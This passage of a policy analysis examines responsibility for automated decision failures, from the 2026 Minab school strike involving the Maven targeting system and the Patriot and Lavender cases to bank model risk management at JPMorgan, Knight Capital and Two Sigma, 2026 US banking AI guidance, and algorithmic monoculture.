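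A civilian harm team could also have looked at the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon began a programme in 2022 to map civilians near potential targets and analyse the risks to them, and ended it in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. The officials who told Bloomberg this were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts. It would have been more likely to do so than the other reviews, because the team would have started by asking who lived, worked or studied nearby, and the playground was visible from space.

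The remaining safeguard was the no-strike list, where the Pentagon records schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that staff knew the list was out of date and that cuts to the office had stopped work on updating it.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff had only days to assess them after negotiations with Iran collapsed, according to The New Indian Express. The time needed to recheck a site is not public, but if it took two hours, rechecking 1,000 sites would take 2,000 hours. About 42 analysts working 16 hours a day could do that in three days. If Central Command could not find the analysts, it could have postponed strikes on fixed sites that nobody had rechecked.

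### What Maven did, and what some staff thought it did

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and presents the result to commanders. Central Command's staff used Maven to prepare the first day's targets. The Minab site went into the system with its old classification, along with many others, and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare such lists. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that much of the work took several minutes with Maven.

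The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was built into Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. None of the accounts establishes that Claude suggested the school. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes in Iran, so Maven's involvement does not set the school strike apart from the others.

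According to officials cited in the Bloomberg investigation, some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, a function it apparently did not have. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract provides.

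This differs from the automation bias in the mammography experiments, where radiologists accepted a wrong rating that they could have checked against the image in front of them. The staff at Central Command who trusted Maven to find old records were relying on a test that nobody had run, and they would have taken the lack of a warning to mean that no records were out of date.

People reviewed the site after Maven recommended it. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally take part in such reviews, and The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high from one stage to the next. TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes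 Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the retired general David Petraeus later said he believed a person had made the decision at Minab. Both men may be right, but if every reviewer relied on the same database entry, their approvals together provided little more assurance than a single approval.

### An unpublished inquiry and a UN finding

In March, The Washington Post (2026) confirmed that a preliminary inquiry into the strike pointed to the US military and that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reported the same month that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the target databases. President Trump continued to say that he did not think the United States had carried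 out the strike.

The full investigation also began in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. It may be less thorough than that suggests. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had held off on ordering the usual detailed review of the intelligence. That review would be needed to explain why nobody acted on the 2019 note.

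In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that they planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress included provisions to force its release, though the House version required release only to a committee. No release had been publicly reported by early December 2026. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained what had happened less than a month after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

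In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had not taken every practicable step to confirm that the building was a military target, and judged this worse than negligence. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but news outlets quote different crimes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes a finding of "indiscriminate attacks" that covers both Minab and a strike on the city of Lamerd, while EconoTimes quotes a finding of making a civilian object the target. Neither finding binds a court, but other investigators could use the evidence. In the mission's view, the attackers had a duty to verify the target whatever their database contained, so an old record could not excuse them.

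### Would the strike have happened without AI?

AI could have contributed to the strike by producing the error, by speeding up the process that let it through, or by giving people false confidence that something was checking for errors. The evidence for each is quite different.

There is little evidence that AI produced the error. In March, Craig Jones of Newcastle University said that nobody could rule out that AI had failed to recognise the school and identified it as a military target. Later reporting makes this less likely, because the database already listed the site as a base, a classification dating from the years when the school and base shared a compound.

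American forces had made a similar mistake without modern AI. In May 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after officials got the address of a Yugoslav arms agency wrong. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that summer that the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old site, which it had left in 1996. The original mistake at Minab was different, but in both cases the records used for checking were years out of date.

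A better argument is that AI mattered because of its speed. Without Maven, staff might have prepared far fewer targets in time. A random third of the targets would have left out the school two times in three, but staff would have chosen targets by priority. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list, and Minab is about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz, so a site recorded as a Guard facility there might well have made a shorter list too. The administration had also demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and commanders without Maven could have tried to deliver it by giving each target even less attention.

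Faster targeting did not have to reduce checking. If software saves two hours on each of 1,000 targets, staff have 2,000 more hours they could use to check old records. Commanders decided how to use the time, and from the published accounts, they seem to have used it mainly to strike more targets sooner.

The contribution of misplaced trust in Maven is the hardest to assess. Staff who knew that nothing was checking the age of the records might have checked some themselves or asked whether anyone else had. CNN's account weakens this explanation because it describes commanders reading real warnings and setting them aside, which a better understanding of Maven would probably not have prevented. Both accounts could still be true of different people. Logs of who saw the alerts, who dismissed them, and what Maven displayed about the age of each record would help settle the question.

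On present evidence, the strike would probably have happened without AI, given the same commanders, database and deadline. AI probably made an assault of that size easier to prepare, and it may have given some staff a reason not to check. Correcting the database entry in 2019 would have done more to prevent the strike than removing Maven in 2026.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the programme that Maven grew out of, blames the command. According to The Decoder, he told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, and described targeting as a profession that had withered over two decades of counterterrorism. Shanahan has an obvious interest in defending the programme, but the evidence about the database supports him. Central Command can also be faulted for how it introduced Maven. It should have told staff what the tool does not check,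 and apparently it either did not tell them or the warning did not work.

### The four questions at Minab

The error was foreseeable. During the war in Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the database system. It was predictable that some buildings in Iran had changed hands or use.

Several checks could have caught the error, but each was optional, understaffed, out of date or open to being overruled. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes an earlier practice in which US forces drew on several intelligence sources, consulted teams about the civilian surroundings and confirmed that a target was lawful before approving a strike. If that practice had still been in force, and staff had followed it, the school would have been much more likely to be spared.

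The harm could also recur, because correcting the entry for Minab would not correct the entries for other fixed sites that analysts had not reached by the first day. CNN's sources said there were many such sites. One school among more than 1,000 targets implies an error rate of about 0.1 percent, but that is a minimum, because strikes on a closed factory or an office that had changed tenants might never have come to light.

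Senior Pentagon officials were pressing analysts to supply targets quickly, and most competent people in the analysts' place would probably have approved a site that the main database, the imagery and their colleagues all seemed to confirm. It is much less clear that other commanders would have set the warnings aside, as these commanders reportedly did. They had the authority to wait, and the former official who considered it unthinkable to skip vetting evidently believed that others would have waited. The failure was structural, but that does not excuse the people who could have changed the arrangement and chose not to.

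### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

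Palantir has therefore built something close to the check that some staff thought they already had. How well it works is unknown, because a count of the errors it caught doesn't show how many it missed. Suppose that analysts checking by hand used to find half of all outdated records, and that they stop checking because Maven now does it. Fewer errors will get through than before if Maven finds 80 percent of them, but more will if it finds only 40 percent, even though staff will feel safer. Central Command could measure how many Maven finds by planting records it knows are outdated, as long as it kept them well away from real operations.

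Maven still cannot correct the main intelligence database. If it flags an old entry and nobody updates the database, any other system that uses the entry will repeat the error. A more lasting fix would connect the tools where analysts record what they notice to the database that others act on, and make someone responsible for answering each note.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot air defence system, which is automated but does not use modern AI, shows what can happen when the machine itself misclassifies an aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet on 23 March, killing both crew members, and Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

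In a January 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and that training exercises had shown this weakness many times before the war. Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attack the designers had prepared for, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many radars, even very rare errors were likely to kill someone.

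In the Tornado case, a British board of inquiry found that the software had mistaken the aircraft for a missile that homes in on radar. The crew followed their rules of engagement, with about a minute to decide and no independent information to check the classification against.

The Patriot deaths look structural on all four questions. Exercises had revealed the weakness, the identification check was unreliable, a second fatal error followed ten days after the first, and the crew who fired on the Tornado acted as the army had trained them. At Minab the record had been wrong for years, so there was plenty of time to correct it. No one could have investigated the Patriot crew's target in a minute, so the crew needed a better identification system or an order to hold fire in more situations.

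### Lavender in Gaza

In a different kind of failure, the Israeli army allegedly measured the error rate of a system called Lavender and accepted it. Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in April 2024 that the army had used Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the army approved general use of the system's lists about two weeks into the war, after a check of several hundred cases found it right about 90 percent of the time. One source said he had spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

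If the sources are right, that review could hardly have found the system's main kind of error, because a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked as a militant would pass a check that he was male. An error rate of 10 percent among 37,000 people would mean about 3,700 were wrongly marked. However, the military did not attack everyone on the list, and the sample of several hundred behind that rate may not represent the whole list.

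The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify or predict who is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine each target against the law and military directives. Outsiders have not been able to check either account against the system's records. The dispute is also about what counts as identification, because a database that only gathers intelligence about a person can still lead a hurried officer to a conclusion, especially if it presents the result as a score or a list.

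The answers to the four questions again depend on whose account is correct. On the officers' account, the army foresaw the errors and measured them, then relied on a review that could not detect them, so they would continue at about the same rate whoever was on duty. On the military's account, the independent examination was a working check, and a wrong target could be an isolated error. An accepted error rate does not by itself show a structural failure. The imaginary cancer screening programme had one too, but it kept a second reader who could catch the first reader's mistakes.

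### What the Pentagon's directive covers

Readers might expect the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, to govern a system like Maven. The 2023 text applies to autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some defensive systems that a person supervises are exempt, such as those that protect a base against sudden or massed missile attack.

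The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. On an ordinary reading, it therefore does not cover software that helps staff prepare a list of targets, even if the list determines where missiles land. One could argue that it does cover such software, because the definition of a weapon system includes related equipment, and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions functions such as drawing an operator's attention to possible targets. This argument is stronger for software built into a particular weapon than for a planning system that serves a whole command.

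Applying the directive to Maven might not have helped at Minab. Several people reviewed the site and a commander approved the strike, so Central Command could have claimed to meet the directive's requirement for human judgment. The realistic testing that the directive calls for might have revealed that Maven did not flag old records, but only if the testers had included some. The directive sets no limit on the age of the intelligence behind a target.

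Decision support remains subject to the law of war, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to the Pentagon's softer guidance on responsible AI. A more specific rule could bar strikes on fixed sites whose records nobody has verified within a set period, and require commanders to sign for any exception and give a reason. Military planners might object that such a rule would slow an opening attack and give the enemy time to respond. That is a real drawback, but the rule could exempt mobile launchers and other immediate threats, which analysts were already checking first. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary proposes a further rule, under which grave civilian harm would trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account.

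The overdue update to the directive, which the Pentagon had still not published in early December 2026, could deal with decision support.

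## Independent challenge: model failures in banks and trading firms

At Minab, several people approved the target, but none seems to have had both the job of questioning its record and the power to delay the strike until someone had checked the record. Large banks have a separate team question their statistical models, because US supervisors have called for effective challenge of those models since 2011. Effective challenge is part of model risk management, probably the most developed regime for examining the basis for a calculated output.

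The regime can fail even where it is in force. JPMorgan's reviewers examined a faulty model in 2012 and approved it. Oversight has been worse at trading firms outside the regime. Nobody at Knight Capital was checking the software that nearly destroyed the firm that year. Staff at Two Sigma knew about weaknesses in its models for more than four years before the firm dealt with them.

### How a bank examines a model

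The bank that refused Daniel over another man's missed payments uses a model that assigns each applicant a 4, 6, 10 or 18 percent chance of default. The bank refuses anyone above 12 percent.

Before anyone can examine this model, the bank must know it exists. An inventory lists every model in use or under development, with enough detail to show what could go wrong. It also shows which models share data. If the merged credit file feeds Daniel's loan score, his card limit and a fraud alert, one mistake produces three wrong outputs that seem to confirm one another. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies therefore describe assessing models together, as well as individually, as sound practice.

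Reviewers then ask whether the model's design makes sense, a quality the agencies call conceptual soundness. They might find that the developers estimated the 10 percent figure from loans made while unemployment was low, and ask what would happen in a recession. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the agencies accept that measuring the model's interpretability or comparing it with other models may be more practical.

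Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what later happened. If the bank lends to 1,000 people whom the model scored at 10 percent, about 100 should default. If 140 do, the model almost certainly underestimates this group's risk, because chance alone would produce a result that bad less than one time in 10,000. But the bank cannot test the 18 percent score this way, because it lends to nobody who has it. If people with that score would really default only 11 percent of the time, the bank is turning away customers it wants and cannot learn this from its own records. To find out, it would have to lend to a few of them as an experiment or buy data from a lender that already does.

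Monitoring repeats these comparisons as customers, products and markets change. Effective challenge applies throughout, and the agencies say the people doing it need expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made. If they lack any one of these, the review can be useless. A junior analyst may understand a flaw but lack the rank to get it fixed. An executive who could stop the model may not understand it, and the developer who understands it best has reasons to defend it.

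### JPMorgan's new risk model

In 2012 a unit of JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders called the man behind the largest positions the "London Whale". The bank's task force reported on the losses in January 2013, and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a longer report that March.

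JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The bank limited the unit's value at risk (VaR), which it calculated as the daily loss that a portfolio should stay within on 95 trading days out of 100. In January 2012 the unit exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its own. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit, while the unit pressed for approval of a new VaR model that it was already developing. Reviewers approved the model at the end of the month, and the unit's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. Over the first quarter, the face value of its credit positions rose from $51 billion to $157 billion.

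The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values, but it divided by their sum instead, which halved the result. For a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, it gave a change of 4.8 percent instead of 9.5 percent. The task force thought this error had probably halved the model's estimate of market volatility and so lowered the VaR. The new model also used a different method, so the formula may not explain the whole fall in VaR.

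JPMorgan had the independent reviewers that the 2011 guidance called for. Its Model Review Group noticed the manual copying and called the process error-prone, but approved the model after asking for only limited tests against past results. The model's developer had never built a VaR model before. The task force found some evidence that the group had hurried because the unit was pressing for approval, and that this may have made it more willing to overlook the problems. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter as $129 million, up from $67 million.

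The reviewers had foreseen errors of this kind and had a check that could have caught this one, since recalculating a single day's change by hand would have exposed the formula. The two models' risk figures for the same portfolio also differed by half, which was a reason to look harder, although the unit expected a lower figure because it thought the old model overstated the risk. The failure was structural, because correcting the formula would have left the manual copying in place, and other reviewers under the same pressure might well have approved the model too. The required review took place, and the review group was separate from the unit and had noticed the weakness, but it approved the model without insisting that the unit fix the spreadsheets first.

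The model's share of the loss is less clear. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and managers usually responded by raising the limit or ignoring the breach. They might have responded the same way if a correct VaR had shown a breach. Traders had also valued their positions in ways that hid some of the losses. The new model probably added to the loss by removing one warning just as the positions were growing fastest.

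Even a correct VaR would have been a poor guide to this portfolio's risk, because it covers a single day and the unit's positions were so large that selling them quickly would have driven prices against the bank. The total loss built up over months and was about 48 times the restated VaR. Checking the arithmetic alone would not have revealed this problem, which illustrates the agencies' warning that a sound model can carry high risk if people misuse it.

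### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital used ordinary automation, without AI or a statistical model. Its failure is useful here because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers, reconstructed it minute by minute. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), settled the case without Knight admitting or denying the findings.

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so that it would stop once an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counting step to another part of the software, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

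In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review.

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when a Knight system began emailing a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

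After the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. Knight's technicians then removed the new code from the seven good servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up over half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices.

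Senior staff at Knight saw the positions building up soon after the market opened. The shares were going into an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not show limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. It also had no connection to the router, so a breach of the limit could not stop the orders. Knight added an average of almost $2.5 million to its positions every second that morning, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within a second. That limit might have been too tight for a normal day, since the account also held positions from other sources, but even a stop at $100 million would have acted in about 40 seconds.

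The four questions have clear answers in Knight's case. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010 partly to stop erroneous orders from automated systems, so the danger was well known. Knight checked orders before they reached the router but did not compare the orders entering it with those leaving it. The failure was structural, because repairing the eighth server would not have prevented a similar slip at the next update, and almost any technician will eventually miss one of eight servers. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, the first under the rule, but Knight had already lost far more.

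Even at a bank, model risk management would not have covered the router, because the 2026 guidance excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A bank that examined only what it called models could therefore check its default scores closely and leave a program that sends orders to the market to be checked by someone else or not at all.

### Two Sigma's unprotected models

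Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, trades its clients' money using computer models that forecast prices. SEC (2025) announced that the firm had failed to address weaknesses in some of these models until August 2023, although employees had recognised the weaknesses by March 2019.

Many employees at Two Sigma could edit a database that held settings for models already in use, so they could change how a model traded after the firm had approved it. One researcher made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments it would not otherwise have made. Some funds and accounts earned over $400 million more than they would have, while others earned about $165 million less. The firm repaid the $165 million during the investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. In September 2025 federal prosecutors charged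 the researcher with fraud, alleging that he had altered the models to increase his pay.

Outcomes analysis alone could easily have missed this, because the changes produced more gains than losses across all clients. A manager who looked only at the total might have been pleased, even though some clients lost money. Finding the problem required comparing the settings in use with those the firm had approved, a check that a program could run every night.

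In this case, the four questions do not all lead to the same conclusion. Employees had foreseen the danger and described it. No effective check prevented the changes, and after the firm reversed the first, anyone with the same access could have made more. But most researchers in the same post would not have altered live models without permission, so the researcher bears responsibility for what he did. The managers are separately responsible for leaving the database open for more than four years. The failure was structural, because the firm relied on everyone with access behaving well.

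The employees who noticed the weakness evidently had the expertise to challenge the models, but they lacked the authority to do so, or a manager with authority who would act. The SEC also penalised Two Sigma, as a separate violation, for requiring departing employees to state in exit agreements that they had not complained to any government agency. Such a term can discourage employees whose managers have ignored them from complaining to an agency, which is the only step they have left.

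### What changed in the 2026 guidance

In its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve told banks to review each model at least once a year and subject it to effective challenge. The document was formally only guidance, but according to a commentary in the trade newspaper American Banker, the Government Accountability Office later concluded that it was a rule under the law that lets Congress review agency rules. Banks had reason to treat it as a rule, since examiners could criticise them for falling short.

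In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps most of the old ideas, including effective challenge, but reduces the pressure to apply them. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. How closely a bank examines a model should depend on how much money is at stake and what the model is for, and a bank may do little more than list and monitor the models it judges immaterial. Examiners will no longer criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

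Some of the new flexibility would have been relevant at JPMorgan. The agencies accept that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validating it. In that case, they describe it as sound practice to explain the model's limitations to the people involved and to restrict or closely monitor its use. The Chief Investment Office could have reported both VaR figures until the reviewers had finished, while keeping its limits tied to the higher one. That would have met its wish for speed without allowing it to take more risk on the basis of an untested model.

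The agencies acknowledge that a bank may never see the code or data behind a model it buys from a vendor. They still expect sound practice to include learning how the vendor designed the model and comparing its outputs with results at the bank. This resembles local validation in a hospital, and small banks face the same difficulties with it as small hospitals.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In June, Quartz (2026) still described the request as a plan. By then, examiners were raising AI in routine examinations, and Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had said that the agencies should assess whether their guidance was fit for the future.

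In the United Kingdom, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, took effect in May 2024 and defines a model as something whose output can be qualitative as well as numerical. A program that drafts loan memos therefore fits this definition much more easily than the American one. The statement also asks banks to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework and to consider applying some of the controls for models to important rule-based software. It applies in full only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, so many smaller lenders are outside it.

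### The OCC's framework for generative AI

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI. The OCC calls AI "super intelligence" throughout the document, following an executive order. It used AI to help prepare the framework and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls more to the harm a failure could do than to the system's technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example that a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. Knight's router supports this view. The table condenses the framework's four tiers as set out in *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

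| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The system acts with little or no human involvement, and its effects are serious and hard to reverse | Making payments, deciding on credit in real time, sending orders to a market |
| High | The system acts while a person monitors it, or gives advice that carries great weight | Helping to underwrite loans, contacting customers, resolving money-laundering alerts |
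| Moderate | The system gives advice that a person must approve, and the bank can reverse the effects | Summarising documents for loan memos |
| Low | The system takes no action and has no access to customer or financial data | Answering employees' general questions |

A bank that uses a language model to summarise documents for loan memos could place it in the moderate tier because a credit officer must approve each memo. That is reasonable only if the officers catch most of the mistakes, so the bank has to measure how many they catch. If they miss 40 percent of the serious errors, as in the earlier example of 2,000 memos a month, the model has more influence on lending than the tier suggests and begins to resemble AI-assisted underwriting. Crowell & Moring advise banks to keep records that show whether reviewers intervened, and quote the OCC's warning against reducing a person's role to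 "a nominal click".

Besides a human in the loop, the OCC describes a human on the loop, who monitors the system instead of approving each output. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a monitor should have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Knight's senior staff probably had the authority, but they lacked the practical ability because they had no alert, no visible limit and no quick way to stop the router.

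The framework would also apply if a bank's AI agent did something similar to what happened at Two Sigma. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the OCC as writing that activity outside an approved purpose may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". The OCC suggests stating a system's purpose in testable terms. A bank might specify that an agent may answer questions about fees but may not waive fees, and then search its logs for waived fees. It would be much harder to check whether an agent "helps customers appropriately".

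When assessing explainability, examiners may consider whether staff can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies the bank's legal duties, such as giving reasons to a refused borrower, according to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). If examiners take this standard seriously, it will be hard to meet with a language model, because the experiments with planted hints found that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what changed its answer. A bank could file a clear, sensible rationale for every decision without being able to show that any of them was the actual basis for the decision.

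The OCC includes independent challenge in its framework alongside internal audit, and suggests more independent validation where the consequences of failure are greater. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary or when a supplier's update can change its behaviour. Reviewers who approved a language model in March may have no evidence about the version in use in June. They would have to repeat at least some of their tests after every significant change, and the supplier would have to tell the bank about the change.

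None of this binds a bank, and Mayer Brown point out that the OCC mostly writes about what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which applies only to institutions it supervises. But other supervisors are also looking at AI. Crowell & Moring cite an October Reuters report that all three federal agencies were asking banks about their AI controls, and note that the association of state bank supervisors had released its own framework in September.

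Examiners who find a weakness also have less power to insist on a remedy. Since 2 November 2026, the OCC and the FDIC can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank fix something, only if the bank has broken a banking-related law or has an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk. The test allows examiners to act before any loss occurs, but they might struggle to meet it in a case like JPMorgan's in February 2012, when the best evidence of how much the unit could lose came from the model that had just halved the estimate. They would have needed to examine the size of the positions rather than rely on the VaR.

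### Relief from box-ticking or loss of a duty

Supporters see the 2026 changes as proportionate. The OCC presented the April guidance as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies*, which covers the wider reforms, argues that examinations had become a "check-the-box" exercise and that the new standards let examiners judge which problems matter. The American Banker commentary is critical overall but agrees that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models was creating uncertainty and slowing their careful use.

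JPMorgan's case gives this view some support. The bank's review group had reviewed the model and the approval was documented, so more paperwork would not have helped. A small bank that uses its limited staff time to document a harmless model has less left for a dangerous one. A guideline written for formulas that stay the same for years is also poorly suited to software that a supplier updates every few months.

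Critics answer that the agencies have removed a duty from the systems that are hardest to examine. The American Banker commentary approves of dropping a framework that does not fit but objects to leaving nothing in its place, and it predicted that examiners would still ask banks how they challenge generative AI. The OCC's November framework has since partly met this objection, but it only lists things to consider. In 2022 an OCC official told Congress that a bank might be unable to apply model risk management to a system it could not explain, according to Mayer Brown's *Supervisory Expectations For Artificial Intelligence Outlined By US OCC* (2022). The OCC then saw this as a potential danger to the bank's soundness. Four years later, the agencies left generative AI out because it was novel, they said, while banks were preparing to use more of it. Quartz reports that JPMorgan planned to deploy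 agents in 2026 that could work for hours without human intervention.

Some critics doubt that banks will keep up the work unprompted. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, argued in *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (2025) that market discipline alone does not stop banks from taking excessive risks, and that weaker supervision would make it harder for examiners to act in time. He was speaking about supervision in general, before the new guidance appeared. Knight was not a bank, but its experience fits his argument, because it stood to lose everything from a runaway router and still had no automatic stop. Mondaq reports that cuts at the agencies have reduced the number of experienced examiners, which matters more under rules that rely on their judgement.

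The change is most concerning because it may weaken reviewers inside a bank. The failures at JPMorgan and Two Sigma happened mainly because people who had seen the weakness lacked the standing to get it fixed. A reviewer who wants to delay a profitable model can no longer warn her managers that examiners will criticise the bank for ignoring the guidance. She has to persuade them that the model is dangerous, perhaps before it has lost any money. Her argument may be enough in a well-run bank, but it probably won't be in a unit that is already over its risk limit and in a hurry.

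It is too early to know whether the change will lead to more failures. Supervisors could find out sooner by tracking how many models banks use without validation, how many staff validate models, and how often they reject a model or require changes. A bank can use its rate of rejections and required changes to test its own reviewers. Suppose they approved all 200 models they reviewed last year without requiring any changes. If only 1 model in 50 had a serious flaw, the chance that all 200 were sound would be about 2 percent. The reviewers may have persuaded developers to fix some flaws informally before submitting their models, and the bank should ask them for examples. If they have none, they are either missing flaws or unable to do anything about them.

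## Shared reliance: many institutions using the same model or rating

A correlated failure occurs when several institutions go wrong in the same cases because they rely on the same thing, such as a model, a data source or a rating. If ten banks use the same model, its mistakes affect the same people at all ten. Reviewers inside a bank, however expert and independent, see only that bank's decisions, which cannot show this pattern. Each institution may have chosen sensibly, since a widely used product is often the most accurate one on sale. Researchers call the use of the same or similar algorithms by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with fields planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

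### Ten lenders

Suppose that 100,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to ten lenders, and that every lender wrongly refuses 10 percent of them. If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a particular applicant is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in 10 billion. About 65 percent of applicants will get at least one refusal, but practically all will find a loan. If the lenders share one model, all ten will refuse the same 10,000 people.

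Few people apply to ten lenders. Suppose an applicant gives up after three, and each lender has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing them. The chance that all three do so is 1 in 1,000 if their models err independently, and 1 in 10 if they share a model. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so a lender that validates only its own model cannot tell whether its applicants face independent models or a shared one.

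Buying different models may not make the errors independent. Suppose half of each lender's wrong refusals involve the same 5,000 people, recent immigrants whose nearly empty credit files cause errors in every model. All ten lenders will refuse those 5,000, even if their models have nothing else in common.

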